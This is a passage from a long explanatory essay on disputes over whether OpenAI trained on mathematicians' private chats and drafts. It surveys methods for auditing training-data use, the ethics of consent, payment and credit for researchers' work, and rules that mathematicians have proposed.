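4. Check whether any of this material went into the model that solved the problem, or into an older model from which it inherited weights.
5. Search the agents' logs for direct access to users' files or conversations.

If the mathematicians' settings or plans excluded all their work from training, and the auditor can confirm that OpenAI's systems followed those rules, the audit could end at the first step, without examining the model. The Next Web says the facts that would help settle Buckmaster and Alpöge's case include which products and plans they used and whether their data was eligible for training. Thom asks for the same information about his own account, the relevant datasets and model versions, and a definition of the de-identified data.

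De-identification makes the second step harder, but an auditor can search for the mathematics instead of the mathematician's name. Thom could supply a saved chat, and the auditor could search the training data for its sentences and formulas. A search for identical passages is reliable if the data is complete, but a search for paraphrases will miss some, particularly if a model has already rewritten the material.

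If the search finds one of Thom's chats in the training data, that would not show that the chat helped with the proof. The model might have learned nothing useful from it, or learned the same technique from the 2019 paper. OpenAI would still have to correct Sellke's answer if it was meant to cover training. If the search finds nothing, the conclusion that the chats weren't in the training data is only as reliable as OpenAI's records. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for this kind of audit at a large AI company.

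Records kept for lawsuits would probably not be enough to tell whether unpublished mathematics helped OpenAI's models. OpenAI's court-ordered duty to keep deleted chats ended before most of Buckmaster and Alpöge's project took place. *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI* reports that another order required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs in a copyright case 20 million de-identified chats. If that sample came from, say, 20 billion chats, any particular one would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included. Chat logs also don't show what OpenAI later selected for training.

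### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Membership inference means trying to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method is to measure the probability the model assigns to each word of the text. If the probabilities are unusually high, the model may have been trained on the text. A better method is to compare them with the probabilities from other models that were never trained on the text, because some sentences are easy to predict anyway.

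Researchers often measure the accuracy of such tests by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text outside the training data. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues tested open models with up to 12 billion weights and found that most tests did barely better than guessing. Large models usually train on each text only a few times among billions of others, and many texts outside the training data closely resemble texts in it.

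Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs much more computation because it compares a model with many specially trained reference models. On models with up to a billion weights, the test did better than guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic conditions. If the scores for seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.7 that wrongly flags 5% of unseen texts will detect only about 18% of seen ones.

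This test wouldn't settle the argument, whether or not it flagged one of Thom's chats. If there were a 20% chance beforehand that OpenAI had trained on the chat, a flag would raise it to about 47%, and no flag would lower it only to about 18%.

A group of texts can provide stronger evidence of training use than a single text. Maini and colleagues (2024) combined several tests over many documents and correctly distinguished texts used in training from texts that were not, in parts of the Pile, a large public dataset. Their method needs comparison texts of the same kind that were definitely not in the model's training data.

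Thom's opt-out might supply such a comparison. If OpenAI kept its promise, the model should not have been trained on his chats from July, but it could have been trained on those from before 29 June. An investigator could check whether the model predicts the earlier chats better than the later ones. But the subject of his research may have changed between the two periods, which could produce the same difference. Equal scores wouldn't be conclusive either, because OpenAI might have trained on both sets or neither. Buckmaster and Alpöge have almost a year of drafts to test, but their subject changed as they made progress, and the drafts overlap with published work on forcing.

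The tests also look for traces of particular wording. The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* distinguishes such traces from a technique that a model learns when a company trains it on material derived from chats, even if none of the original sentences survive. For example, if OpenAI had another model turn a chat into a practice problem for training, a test on the original chat could easily miss that use.

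### Planted marker text

A mathematician who expects a dispute can prepare a better test. She generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, and puts it in her drafts. Later, someone measures the probability that the company's model assigns to each string. If the model had never trained on the drafts, the planted string would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of receiving the highest probability.

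Using random strings solves a problem that Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified in ordinary membership inference. Without a comparable set of texts that the model hasn't seen, nobody can know how often a test wrongly indicates that a company trained on a text. The mathematician can calculate this false alarm rate for random strings from the method used to choose them.

But the marker has to appear often enough for the model to learn it. Wei and colleagues (2024) studied strings of random-looking characters already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights. They could detect a string reliably only if it occurred at least about 90 times. Meeus and colleagues (2024) planted text in documents used to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. Even 1,000 repetitions of their longer markers gave an AUC of only 0.75, and they couldn't detect medium-length markers repeated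 100 times.

A person can easily type a marker 90 times, but a company's filters may remove repeated or meaningless text before training. If they removed the marker, the test would be negative even if the rest of the draft was used for training. A positive result would show that text from the draft entered training, but not that the mathematics in it helped.

Buckmaster, Alpöge and Thom can no longer plant markers for the models in dispute, but their old sessions might contain accidental ones. Programming tools often label versions of a file with long random-looking codes, and a project kept in Codex for months could repeat some of them many times. OpenAI could test the Navier–Stokes model for those codes, provided it had not filtered them out and they had never appeared on a public website. Thom's conversations are less likely to contain such codes.

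### Tracing a proof back to its sources

Influence functions address a more useful question than whether a model saw a draft. They estimate how much the draft changed the probability that the model would write a particular passage, such as the crucial step of a proof. In simplified form:

*influence ≈ g(proof) · H⁻¹ · g(draft)*

Here *g* is a gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of a text. The influence is positive if the changes that make the draft more likely also make the proof more likely. *H* measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each change, so its inverse gives more importance to changes that the other data hardly constrains.

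*H* is too large to calculate exactly for a modern model, so researchers use approximations. Grosse and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found training texts related in meaning to a model's answers, but the estimated influence fell almost to zero when they reversed the order of key phrases. A method this sensitive to wording might overlook a draft that expressed the same idea differently.

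Chang and colleagues (2024) traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model back through more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their method was the best at finding texts that affected the model's predictions, but keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the facts. The text that teaches a model to produce an answer may therefore not be the text that contains it. Li and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly on most of several other language-model tasks.

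In Thom's case, an investigator could estimate how much his chats and the 2019 paper each influenced the proof's crucial step. If the paper scored far higher, this would support OpenAI's explanation. Close scores would be less useful, because the chats and the paper discuss the same techniques.

Influence on the Navier–Stokes proof is harder to trace. The agents that produced it wrote about 130 billion tokens and passed ideas to one another, so a draft might have influenced an early message that doesn't appear in the final proof. An investigator would have to find that message first. Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because a single reward can change which attempts the model makes later and then trains on, and the standard formula doesn't account for this effect.

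### Training again without the data

The most convincing test of whether a draft helped is to retrain the same model without it and compare the results. Everything else has to stay the same, including the amount of training and the order of the remaining data. Any older model or reward model that learned from the draft also has to be retrained without it, or the draft could still have an indirect effect.

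Training and problem-solving both involve chance, so comparing one pair of models is not enough. If the original solves Navier–Stokes and the retrained version fails, the difference may be due to luck. Even if the drafts had a very large effect, such as raising the success rate from 60% to 90%, investigators would need about 30 attempts with each version to have a good chance of detecting it.

Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote for all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, and 60 such attempts would cost about $390 million, not counting any retraining. OpenAI's own costs may be lower, but few companies would pay anything near that much to answer a question about one user's drafts.

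A cheaper version would use two smaller models. Investigators could include the drafts in one model's training and replace them in the other's with an equal amount of public mathematics on the same subject, then measure how likely each model is to propose the crucial step. Repeating this with several pairs would show whether the drafts can help a model of that kind. It would not show that they helped the much larger model OpenAI used, which may already have learned enough from published papers.

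This experiment would probably work better for Thom than for Buckmaster and Alpöge, because the investigators could test a single short proposition and compare his chats with the paper the proposition depends on. The Navier–Stokes proof is about 100 pages long, and its useful ideas came from many agents. In either case, the mathematicians would have to hand over more of their private work.

### Who could run the tests

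Outsiders can compare the published proofs, and the mathematicians can release their own chats and account settings. OpenAI holds the remaining evidence. Membership tests and marker tests need the probabilities that its unreleased models assign to a text, influence functions need the models' weights, and an audit needs the training data and its records.

An outside auditor could work inside the company without making any of this public. AGMAI, an independent advisory group of nine prominent mathematicians and physicists, is the obvious group of experts to involve, but its stated task is to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of mathematical results. The group came together after OpenAI approached some of its members, and they have no power over the company's decisions. They could judge whether an unpublished idea appears in a proof, but they would need help from people with access to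 OpenAI's data systems to establish how it got there.

The easiest useful step would be for OpenAI to publish the last date on which it added user data to the non-sofic model and the last date for the Navier–Stokes model, counting any older models whose weights these models inherited. If the non-sofic date came before Thom's conversations began, that would support Sellke's denial. If the Navier–Stokes date came before early July 2026, that would explain the denial of 9 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge's earlier drafts would still need an audit unless the pair's settings had kept those drafts out of training altogether.

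## Is it unfair to train on researchers' unpaid work?

A company can treat researchers unfairly without breaking the law or its own terms, so the question would remain even if OpenAI proved that it never trained on Thom's or Buckmaster's drafts. The case for unfairness is strongest when a company trains on an expert's unpublished work only because she never changed a default setting. It is much weaker for published papers, which anyone may learn from, although researchers can still object when a model uses their ideas without credit.

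### Consent

The objection from consent is that a company needs a person's agreement to train on her unpublished work, and that leaving a setting alone is not agreement. Training is on by default on ChatGPT's personal plans, so if a mathematician has never opened the settings page, her setting does not show what she wants. Leaving it on could count as agreement only if she knew about the setting, understood roughly what it allowed, and could refuse without losing much.

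OpenAI meets the last of these conditions, since users can opt out in seconds and keep the product. Its terms are also public. Accepting terms without reading them, as people routinely do with banks and airlines, is reasonable only when the terms contain roughly what a customer would expect. An airline passenger expects terms about delays and lost luggage, and would be surprised to find that they let the airline copy a manuscript in her suitcase. A researcher who pays for a Pro plan may be just as surprised to learn that OpenAI can train on her drafts.

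The objection therefore holds for people who didn't know about the setting, though there are probably fewer of them since the disputes of 2026. Anthropic comes closer to real consent by making users choose. But an author who uploads a co-author's draft can't consent on the co-author's behalf.

The complaint about published papers is that researchers didn't expect them to be used this way. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, developers have exploited licences and access arrangements that nobody wrote with AI in mind. A doctoral student at Caltech argues in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that many scientists expected their work to become the common property of humanity, not material for private companies.

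In *The Leiden Declaration*, a critical essay, the mathematician Bachman (2026) starts from the same idea of common property but reaches the opposite conclusion. Bachman argues that if proven mathematics belongs to humanity, then using all of it to build systems that find more is a good use. Authors have never been able to choose who reads their published theorems, even if the reader is a hedge fund or a rival they dislike, and open publication has always meant accepting uses that nobody foresaw.

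Bachman's reply is convincing about ideas, but it doesn't settle whether a company may copy the text, which is a question of copyright law. It also doesn't apply to private drafts, because researchers have not yet offered those to anyone.

### What counts as exploitation?

Companies can also point out, correctly, that researchers get a capable tool in return, which is worth a lot to many of them. But a deal can benefit both sides and still be exploitative. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both gain, since the hiker values her life far above $1,000, but the seller has taken unfair advantage of her.

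It is hard to explain what makes the price unfair. The seller's share of the joint gain can't be the reason, because a hiker who values her life at $1 million gets 99.9% of the gain herself. Similarly, a mathematician may gain much more from ChatGPT than OpenAI gains from her chats, but this doesn't prove that the deal is fair.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed testing whether a price is fair by comparing it with the one people would agree to in a competitive market, with good information and no undue pressure. By this test, most chats would be worth very little, because millions of people supply similar ones. An expert's correction of a proof might be worth more. Prolific offered £20–25 an hour for Lean tasks, so there is at least some market for this kind of work.

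ChatGPT Plus subscribers pay the same whether or not they allow training on their chats, so those who allow it get nothing extra for their data. This weakens the argument that free or cheap access to a chatbot could be the payment. OpenAI does give some API customers free daily use in exchange for their data. If training on chats keeps the price down for everyone, as a company could argue, then users who share their data are subsidising those who don't.

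Wertheimer's critics doubt that his conditions identify what is unfair. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, universities fairly charge students for knowledge they lack, and it can be fair for someone who forgot her lunch to pay more for a sandwich. So some gaps in information and some kinds of pressure are acceptable, and a further principle is needed to distinguish them from the unfair ones.

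Other philosophers look for the wrong elsewhere, with different results for AI training:

- Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that worsened the victim's terms. A low price for data would not be enough, but a company that had built its lead on pirated books might qualify.
- Nicholas Vrousalis holds that the wrong is domination, meaning that one side uses its power over the other to enrich itself. What matters then is whether researchers can realistically refuse to use these products, and less what they get for their data.
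- Benjamin Ferguson has argued that an exploiter must also believe, or ought to have believed, that the gain wrongs the other person. Companies that had never heard the complaint might have had an excuse, but by late 2026 the large ones have heard it many times.

In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson argues against the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair.

A company's strongest defence is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim, which holds that if a company has no duty to offer a deal, then a voluntary deal that benefits both sides and harms nobody else cannot be worse than no deal. OpenAI had no duty to offer anyone a chatbot. Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the claim, but even if it is correct, two of its conditions may not hold here. A user who doesn't know about the training setting has not clearly agreed to the deal voluntarily,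 and a model that takes over mathematicians' work may harm people who never used it.

### Data as labour

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues propose that companies treat users' data, at least partly, as work that deserves payment. They argue that treating data as free ignores users' part in creating it, gives them little reason to supply better data, and distributes the gains unequally.

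Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, attribute the low price of data to the small number of buyers. In a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, that buyer holds the price down and buys less than a competitive market would supply, which is wasteful as well as bad for sellers. Lanier and Weyl therefore expect payment to bring better data and faster growth. They propose data labour unions, which could bargain with companies, organise strikes and certify the quality of members' data.

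One objection is that clicking and searching are hardly work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Kim and Vincent partly concede this in *Are We Horses? Rethinking Data as Labor*, calling such activity a "thin form of labor". The objection is weaker for the mathematician in the invented case, who needs training and effort to find the error in a proof.

She does that work for herself, though, and OpenAI benefits from it only as a by-product. People do sometimes pay for by-products. Bees pollinate orchards while they collect nectar, and almond growers in California pay beekeepers to bring their hives because the growers need the bees and the beekeepers can take them elsewhere. A mathematician can take her chats elsewhere too, but no company is likely to notice.

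### What is one person's contribution worth?

A company could argue that it owes a researcher nothing because removing her data would barely change the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million contributors raise a model's value by a billion dollars, after the company's costs. The average share is $1,000, but if one contributor withdraws, nobody can measure the difference.

The two results are compatible because contributors know many of the same things. Suppose the billion dollars comes from 50,000 techniques worth $20,000 each, and each technique appears in 20 contributors' chats. If one contributor withdraws, the model can still learn her technique from the other 19, so the company loses nothing. If all 20 withdraw, the company loses $20,000, or $1,000 per contributor.

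A person's marginal contribution is what the company would lose if she withdrew and everyone else stayed. Her average contribution is the group's total divided by the number of people. When people's contributions overlap, their marginal contributions add up to less than the total. In this example they add up to zero, so the company could truthfully tell each contributor that her data made no difference, even though the group produced a billion dollars.

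Whether the company exploits anyone depends on whether fair pay is measured by marginal or average product. The economist Joan Robinson wrote in 1933 that an employer exploits workers by paying them less than their marginal product. By Robinson's standard, a contributor whose marginal product is zero isn't exploited by being paid nothing. If fair pay depends on the average product, the same contributor can claim up to $1,000.

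Neither measure is satisfactory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that marginal pay depends on how many other people do the same job, so identical work can earn different amounts. Average pay ignores real differences in what people contribute. Suppose one more mathematician joins with a technique worth $20,000 that nobody else knows. The company loses $20,000 if she withdraws, but an equal division gives her only about $1,000.

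The economist Lloyd Shapley found a way to account for both overlap and rarity. In his method, participants join one at a time in random order, and each gets credit for the value she adds on arrival. Her Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. An ordinary contributor has a one-in-20 chance of being the first to bring her technique, so her value is $20,000 ÷ 20, or $1,000. The specialist is always the first to bring hers, so her value is $20,000.

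But the data is worth nothing without a company to train the model, so the company should count as a participant too. An ordinary contributor then adds value only if the company joins before all 20 people who know her technique and she joins before the other 19. The chance of that is 1/21 × 1/20, or one in 420, so her share falls to about $48.

| Way of calculating the share | Ordinary contributor | Specialist with a unique technique |
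|---|---|---|
| Loss if she alone withdraws | $0 | $20,000 |
| Equal division among contributors | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Shapley value, contributors only | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Shapley value, company included | $48 | $10,000 |
| Company bargains with one union, which divides its half equally | $500 | $500 |

The last two rows show why a data union is appealing. Contributors who act separately can replace one another, while nobody in the example can replace the company. If they all act together, each side needs the other, and an even split gives each contributor $500. A specialist would earn more by acting alone, so the union would have to pay her more to keep her.

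The "one person changes nothing" reply therefore works against an individual who wants payment for ordinary chats, but not against a claim by researchers as a group. It is also weakest against specialists in small fields, who may know things that appear nowhere else. In practice, nobody could fill in this table for a real model, because measuring even one person's effect would require expensive retraining.

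The reply that one person's data adds nothing also undermines the case for training by default. If the reply is right, a company loses nothing by leaving out any one person who hasn't agreed. It would lose something only by leaving out everyone who hasn't agreed, and in that case their data, taken together, is valuable.

### Credit

Mathematicians rarely get paid for a theorem, so many care more about credit than about money. In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton described a norm among scientists that still fits mathematics well. Under it, findings belong to the whole community, and the discoverer keeps only a claim to recognition. Everyone may use a result but must acknowledge its source.

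*Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term…* (2026) quotes a New York Times interview with Michael Harris of Columbia University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration. Harris calls mathematics one of the few successful gift economies. People give their results away and benefit from what others give. By that standard, it would be odd for a mathematician to demand payment each time a company used her theorem, but she can reasonably expect the company to acknowledge her work and give something back.

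OpenAI gave something back by posting its 722 manuscripts publicly, but it shares much less about how it gets its results. In the same interview, Rodrigo Ochigame of Leiden University, who also helped write the declaration, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the prompts, training data or computing behind an earlier proof.

Bachman agrees that developers must fix missing citations but expects people to get less credit over time anyway. By custom, a paper cites the results it uses directly, not the older results on which those depend. If an AI-written proof relies on a second AI-written proof, which relies on a person's theorem, the first needs to cite only the second. As AI-written proofs multiply, human work will be more steps removed from new proofs. Bachman thinks progress may require accepting this loss of credit.

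He is right about older work. Mathematicians already accept that credit fades, and nobody cites Euclid for the fact that there are infinitely many primes. But leaving out a direct source is unfair by the field's ordinary standards. OpenAI did this in its August 2026 release, when it used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. A company can fix such omissions by searching the literature and correcting its papers, without changing how it trains its models.

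Credit for chats is harder, because a de-identified suggestion no longer has a name attached.

Researchers can also lose credit when someone else announces a result before there is a proof others can understand. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes announcing his best theorem on the last slide of his last conference talk. He never wrote out the proof, and he believes his claim removed anyone else's reason to do so. AI companies may have the same effect on a larger scale. If a company announces a theorem with a proof that hardly anyone can follow, the mathematician who later makes it understandable will get little recognition under the present system.

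Bessis also shows that the system was never entirely fair. He regards two definitions in an unpublished preprint as his real innovation, but his status came from using one of them to solve a famous conjecture. Any scheme that pays or credits people for theorems alone would keep this bias.

### Competition

A researcher who discusses an unfinished idea with a chatbot may be giving it to a company that also publishes mathematics. The Caltech student describes this risk in an earlier essay, *Mathematicians need to act*. The student used to feel safe describing a promising proof strategy to colleagues because writing it up would take one of them three to six months and about 70 pages, but a leading model might do it for about $200.

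András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that scooping is wrong but not new. He has always thought twice before discussing unfinished work. Some people steal ideas deliberately, while others forget a conversation and later "rediscover" what they heard. He compares this forgetting to a model having a conversation in its training data, though he does not claim this happened with Navier–Stokes. He also wants to separate competition from the duties to give credit and keep confidences.

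Nobody owns an open problem, so OpenAI did nothing unfair merely by attempting Navier–Stokes after hearing a rumour. Even the student can't find a moral theory that permits a mathematician to beat a rival by hand but forbids doing so with a language model. It would be unfair for anyone to win by using a rival's private drafts. An AI company is in an unusual position because its competitors write their drafts in its product.

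There is no public evidence that OpenAI used its position this way. But suspicion alone can do damage, because mathematicians who fear it will share less with colleagues as well as with chatbots. This loss of openness isn't inevitable. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician recalls that a colleague who made an AI-assisted discovery related to his or her ongoing work proposed a joint paper instead of publishing first.

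### Displacement and the public good

Experts may also be helping to train their own replacements. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the student raises this as a question of fairness, arguing that companies have taken value from scientists' papers and textbooks and that the resulting models now threaten those scientists' jobs. The student predicts that many young mathematicians will leave within five years.

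Juhász argues that the profession is asking the wrong question, because the public supports mathematics to gain knowledge, not to give mathematicians a rewarding career. He imagines cancer researchers who could find a cure in weeks with AI but refuse because they value the slow process of experiment. In his view, mathematicians who want to keep AI away from certain problems must either accept that a ban delays a public benefit or explain why the public should pay for work that has no public value. Juhász believes that solving the problems does have public value, and mentions that researchers have applied dynamics, differential equations and topological data analysis to cancer.

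The student answers that the public benefits only a little from new theorems and mainly from having mathematicians, who teach calculus and linear algebra and train people for other jobs. *Mathematicians need to act* borrows a comparison from Marcel Goh, a doctoral student at McGill University. A doctor who could use AI to diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, would be wrong to refuse it, but an artist who could use it to finish a commission in a day instead of a week would have no duty to do so. Goh and the Caltech student think most pure mathematicians are more like the artist.

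Both sides have a point. A result about error-correcting codes may soon be useful, while most results in pure mathematics are not urgent. But some results that look useless turn out to matter decades later, and nobody can reliably predict which ones. Juhász therefore has a good case against a general ban on AI in research.

He doesn't show that companies owe nothing to the people who lose out. He compares mathematicians who resist AI to a coachman who insists that the point of travel is the journey. Cars were good for travellers, but coachmen still lost their livelihoods. And AI companies train on mathematicians' proofs, whereas carmakers didn't use coachmen's work to build their engines. Losing a job to a better method isn't in itself unfair, but someone whose work helped create the method has a stronger claim to share in the gains.

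The loss may also be smaller than the student fears. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that mathematicians have supported themselves in very different ways. Galileo had the Medici as patrons, Fermat worked in law, and state-paid university researchers are a fairly recent invention. The essay also predicts that teaching will remain important. This is somewhat reassuring about mathematics, but less so about the careers of people finishing their doctorates now.

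### Complicity

Some mathematicians object more to how companies use their work than to companies taking it. Ochigame says that AI companies train models to prove theorems because they hope this will improve the models' general reasoning. The same models can then help with warfare or mass surveillance. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that mathematicians who fail to act risk becoming complicit. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, the student compares AI development to the Manhattan Project and calls for a boycott.

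The argument depends on mathematical skill carrying over to those other uses. That is plausible, but there is little public evidence of how much training on proofs improves a model's performance in, say, military planning. Bachman adds that any general-purpose technology can have harmful uses and that not all developers welcome them. He cites Anthropic's conflict with the US Defense Department over the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

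Mathematicians have also never been able to control how their work is used. In 1940 G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody was likely to for many years. *Math after AI* points out that number theory now supports cryptography and relativity is essential to GPS, both of which have military uses. The essay uses this example to defend research driven by curiosity, but the example also weakens the objection from complicity, because a mathematician who stays away from AI can still contribute to weapons by publishing a theorem.

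Someone who knowingly helps to improve a model bears more responsibility for its foreseeable uses, including those that developers already sell, than Hardy did for a use he failed to foresee. How much more depends again on whether we measure each person's contribution at the margin or as an average. Researchers who claim an average share of a model's value should also accept an average share of the blame for what it does. If they argue instead that their own chats make no difference to its military uses, the company can use the same reasoning to say that those chats earned it nothing.

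Complicity is mainly a reason for researchers to withdraw, rather than a complaint that a company cheated them. It becomes a complaint about fairness when they had no real choice. If a default setting lets a company train on a pacifist's corrections, for example, she may never find out that she helped build something she would have refused to work on.

### How the objections apply to each route

The same company may treat a paid grader fairly and a chatbot user unfairly, so the objections need to be checked separately for each way the company obtains researchers' work.

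| Objection | Paid work | Personal chats | Published papers | Public corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Weak if experts know the customer and purpose | Strong where training is the default | Weak for ideas, disputed for text | Moderate: people agreed to help readers, not to train a model |
| Fair share | Depends on the pay | Strong for rare expertise, weak for ordinary chats | A claim for researchers as a group | Moderate: companies pay for similar checking |
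| Credit | Weak if the contract settles it | Strong but hard to satisfy | Strong when a direct source is missing | Easy to satisfy by naming the person |
| Competition | Weak unless experts reveal their own research | Strong if a company uses private ideas, which nobody has shown | Weak: anyone may build on them | Weak |
| Displacement | Applies, though experts can price it in | Applies | Applies | Applies |
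| Complicity | Strong: experts choose to help | Moderate: users may not know | Weak: authors can't choose their readers | Moderate: the help is deliberate but also serves readers |

Paid experts have the least reason to complain on their own behalf, but their agreement doesn't cover anyone else. A well-paid specialist might help train a model that replaces a hundred colleagues who had no part in the deal. The specialist may also have felt pressure to accept it, since academic jobs are scarce.

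Public corrections are the least clear case. *Mathematicians need to act* urges mathematicians not to check proofs for AI companies, whether or not the companies pay them. Refusing would deprive a company of free labour and possibly of training data, but it would also leave errors in papers that other mathematicians read. Anyone who publicly reports an error in one of OpenAI's manuscripts necessarily helps both the company and other mathematicians.

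## Which rules have been proposed, and what would each achieve?

Mathematicians have proposed rules on consent and credit, and some want AI companies to pay for the work of understanding AI-written proofs. Credit rules are the easiest to follow and check. Rules on chats and drafts would protect researchers more, but only if an auditor can examine the companies' internal practices, and no company appears to have allowed such an audit. By December 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn from one event, taken advice on releasing its results and promised money, while ChatGPT's personal plans still allowed training by default.

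### What mathematicians have asked for

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, asks mathematical societies and research funders to promote consent before training by drafting sample licences and pressing for publishing agreements that let authors opt out. Unlike a consent rule, an opt-out rule allows a company to train on a paper if its author has said nothing, and most authors will probably say nothing.

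The group also wants mathematicians to have legal representation when they deal with industry, because companies have far more bargaining power and better access to lawyers. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed by late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The group remarks that formal proofs give companies effectively unlimited feedback, so a licence can control little. A licence covers a text, but a company training a theorem prover mainly needs a proof checker and problems, which models can help supply. If an author withholds a paper, the company loses one text but can still train this way. The group wrote before the disputes over Thom's and Buckmaster's drafts, and its request about training concerns authors' rights in publishing, so it would do little for someone worried about a private chat.

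The September letters were less about data. In their *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, current and former Caltech mathematicians opposed a competition for which Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits. They predicted that participants would quickly produce AI-generated mathematics and leave other mathematicians to check it without pay or credit. In *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech ‘Mathathon’*, McKay (2026) reports that 100 teams were to compete on how to use AI responsibly to improve human understanding of mathematics. On 10 September, Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, announced that the company would no longer sponsor the event.

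A day later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, including himself. The signatories argue that solving a famous problem is valuable mainly as a sign of new understanding, and that companies damage the subject by treating such problems as benchmarks. They raise concerns about plagiarism and missing attribution but don't propose a rule on training data. Howlett, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, points out that Tao's signature was notable because he had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier.

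More than 7,000 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who wrote one of the two responses, thinks the letter's objections "will not age well" because mathematicians have repeatedly changed their idea of what counts as understanding. Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, did not sign the letter (*Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, 2026).

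Gowers then joined the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), alongside Martin Hairer, who had signed the declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) explains that the idea for the group came from OpenAI's response to the declaration. The group's members are unpaid and have accepted no limits on what they say in public, apart from confidentiality.

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views, received over 600 replies, and published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. It opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest of the advice is for companies that continue to do so. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week after the advice came out.

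| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| No advanced problems on models closed to other researchers | Reported results from an internal model that had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Proofs written like ordinary papers | Released papers that Avigad and colleagues mostly found impenetrable |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published summaries for ten results |
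| Formal proofs as far as possible | Included complete ones for about 42% of the papers |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total number it had tried |
| Money for human understanding, distributed by existing nonprofits | Offered to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

A week was short notice, and OpenAI had already reported more than 100 solved problems on 21 September. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which mathematicians had launched in September, issued a statement on 7 October that accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. The accusation is fair, but OpenAI did follow parts of the other advice.

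### Eight rules compared

Some of the rules in the table come from these groups. Others would answer complaints that the groups' proposals leave open.

| Rule | Complaint it addresses | Can outsiders check it? | Main cost | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training off unless the user agrees | Consent | The setting, but not what happens to the data | Fewer chats to train on | Asking again until users give in |
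| Research accounts excluded from training | Consent, competition | Only with an audit | Loss of expert chats | A co-author's ordinary account |
| Audited provenance records | None alone, but other rules depend on them | Yes, through the auditor | Staff time and some privacy | Rewriting data so that it loses its label |
| Waiting period | Competition | In part | Later results | Leaving the problem to a company that hasn't agreed |
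| Credit rules | Credit | Yes, for published work | Small | Burying a source in a long list |
| Payment or revenue sharing | Fair share | Payments, but not what the data earned | Whatever the rate is | Calling it a donation |
| Publicly owned models | Complicity, dependence on companies | Yes, if the data is public | Large, and paid by taxpayers | Researchers preferring stronger private models |
| Collective refusal | Any, as a form of pressure | Only roughly | Lost tools, unchecked papers | Hiring the people who don't join |

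### Asking first

Defaults can have a large effect on what people agree to. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. 82% agreed when they had to opt out, 79% when they had to choose without a default, and 42% when they had to opt in. If researchers felt the same way about training, an opt-in rule would get about half as many participants as an opt-out rule, and a forced choice would get nearly as many. But most people approve of organ donation, and researchers may feel differently about training.

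Making users choose, with no answer preselected, is a good way to find out what researchers want, and a company that did this could fairly claim consent. Anyone can check the screen by opening an account. But a company could comply and still ask again every week, or offer a discount to people who agree. It could also keep the exception for feedback, under which one click on "thumbs down" can release a whole conversation for training.

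University accounts already exclude training by default, so a rule on research accounts would mainly help independent researchers and those whose employer hasn't bought such accounts. A company could, for example, exclude any account linked to an ORCID, the identifier that many researchers attach to their papers. Anyone can register for an ORCID for free, so some people who don't do research would claim the protection. The company would lose some data, but this wouldn't harm researchers. The exclusion would also have to cover anything the company makes from a chat, such as practice problems or a reward model, because otherwise the mathematics in the chat could still reach the next model.

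### Letting an auditor in

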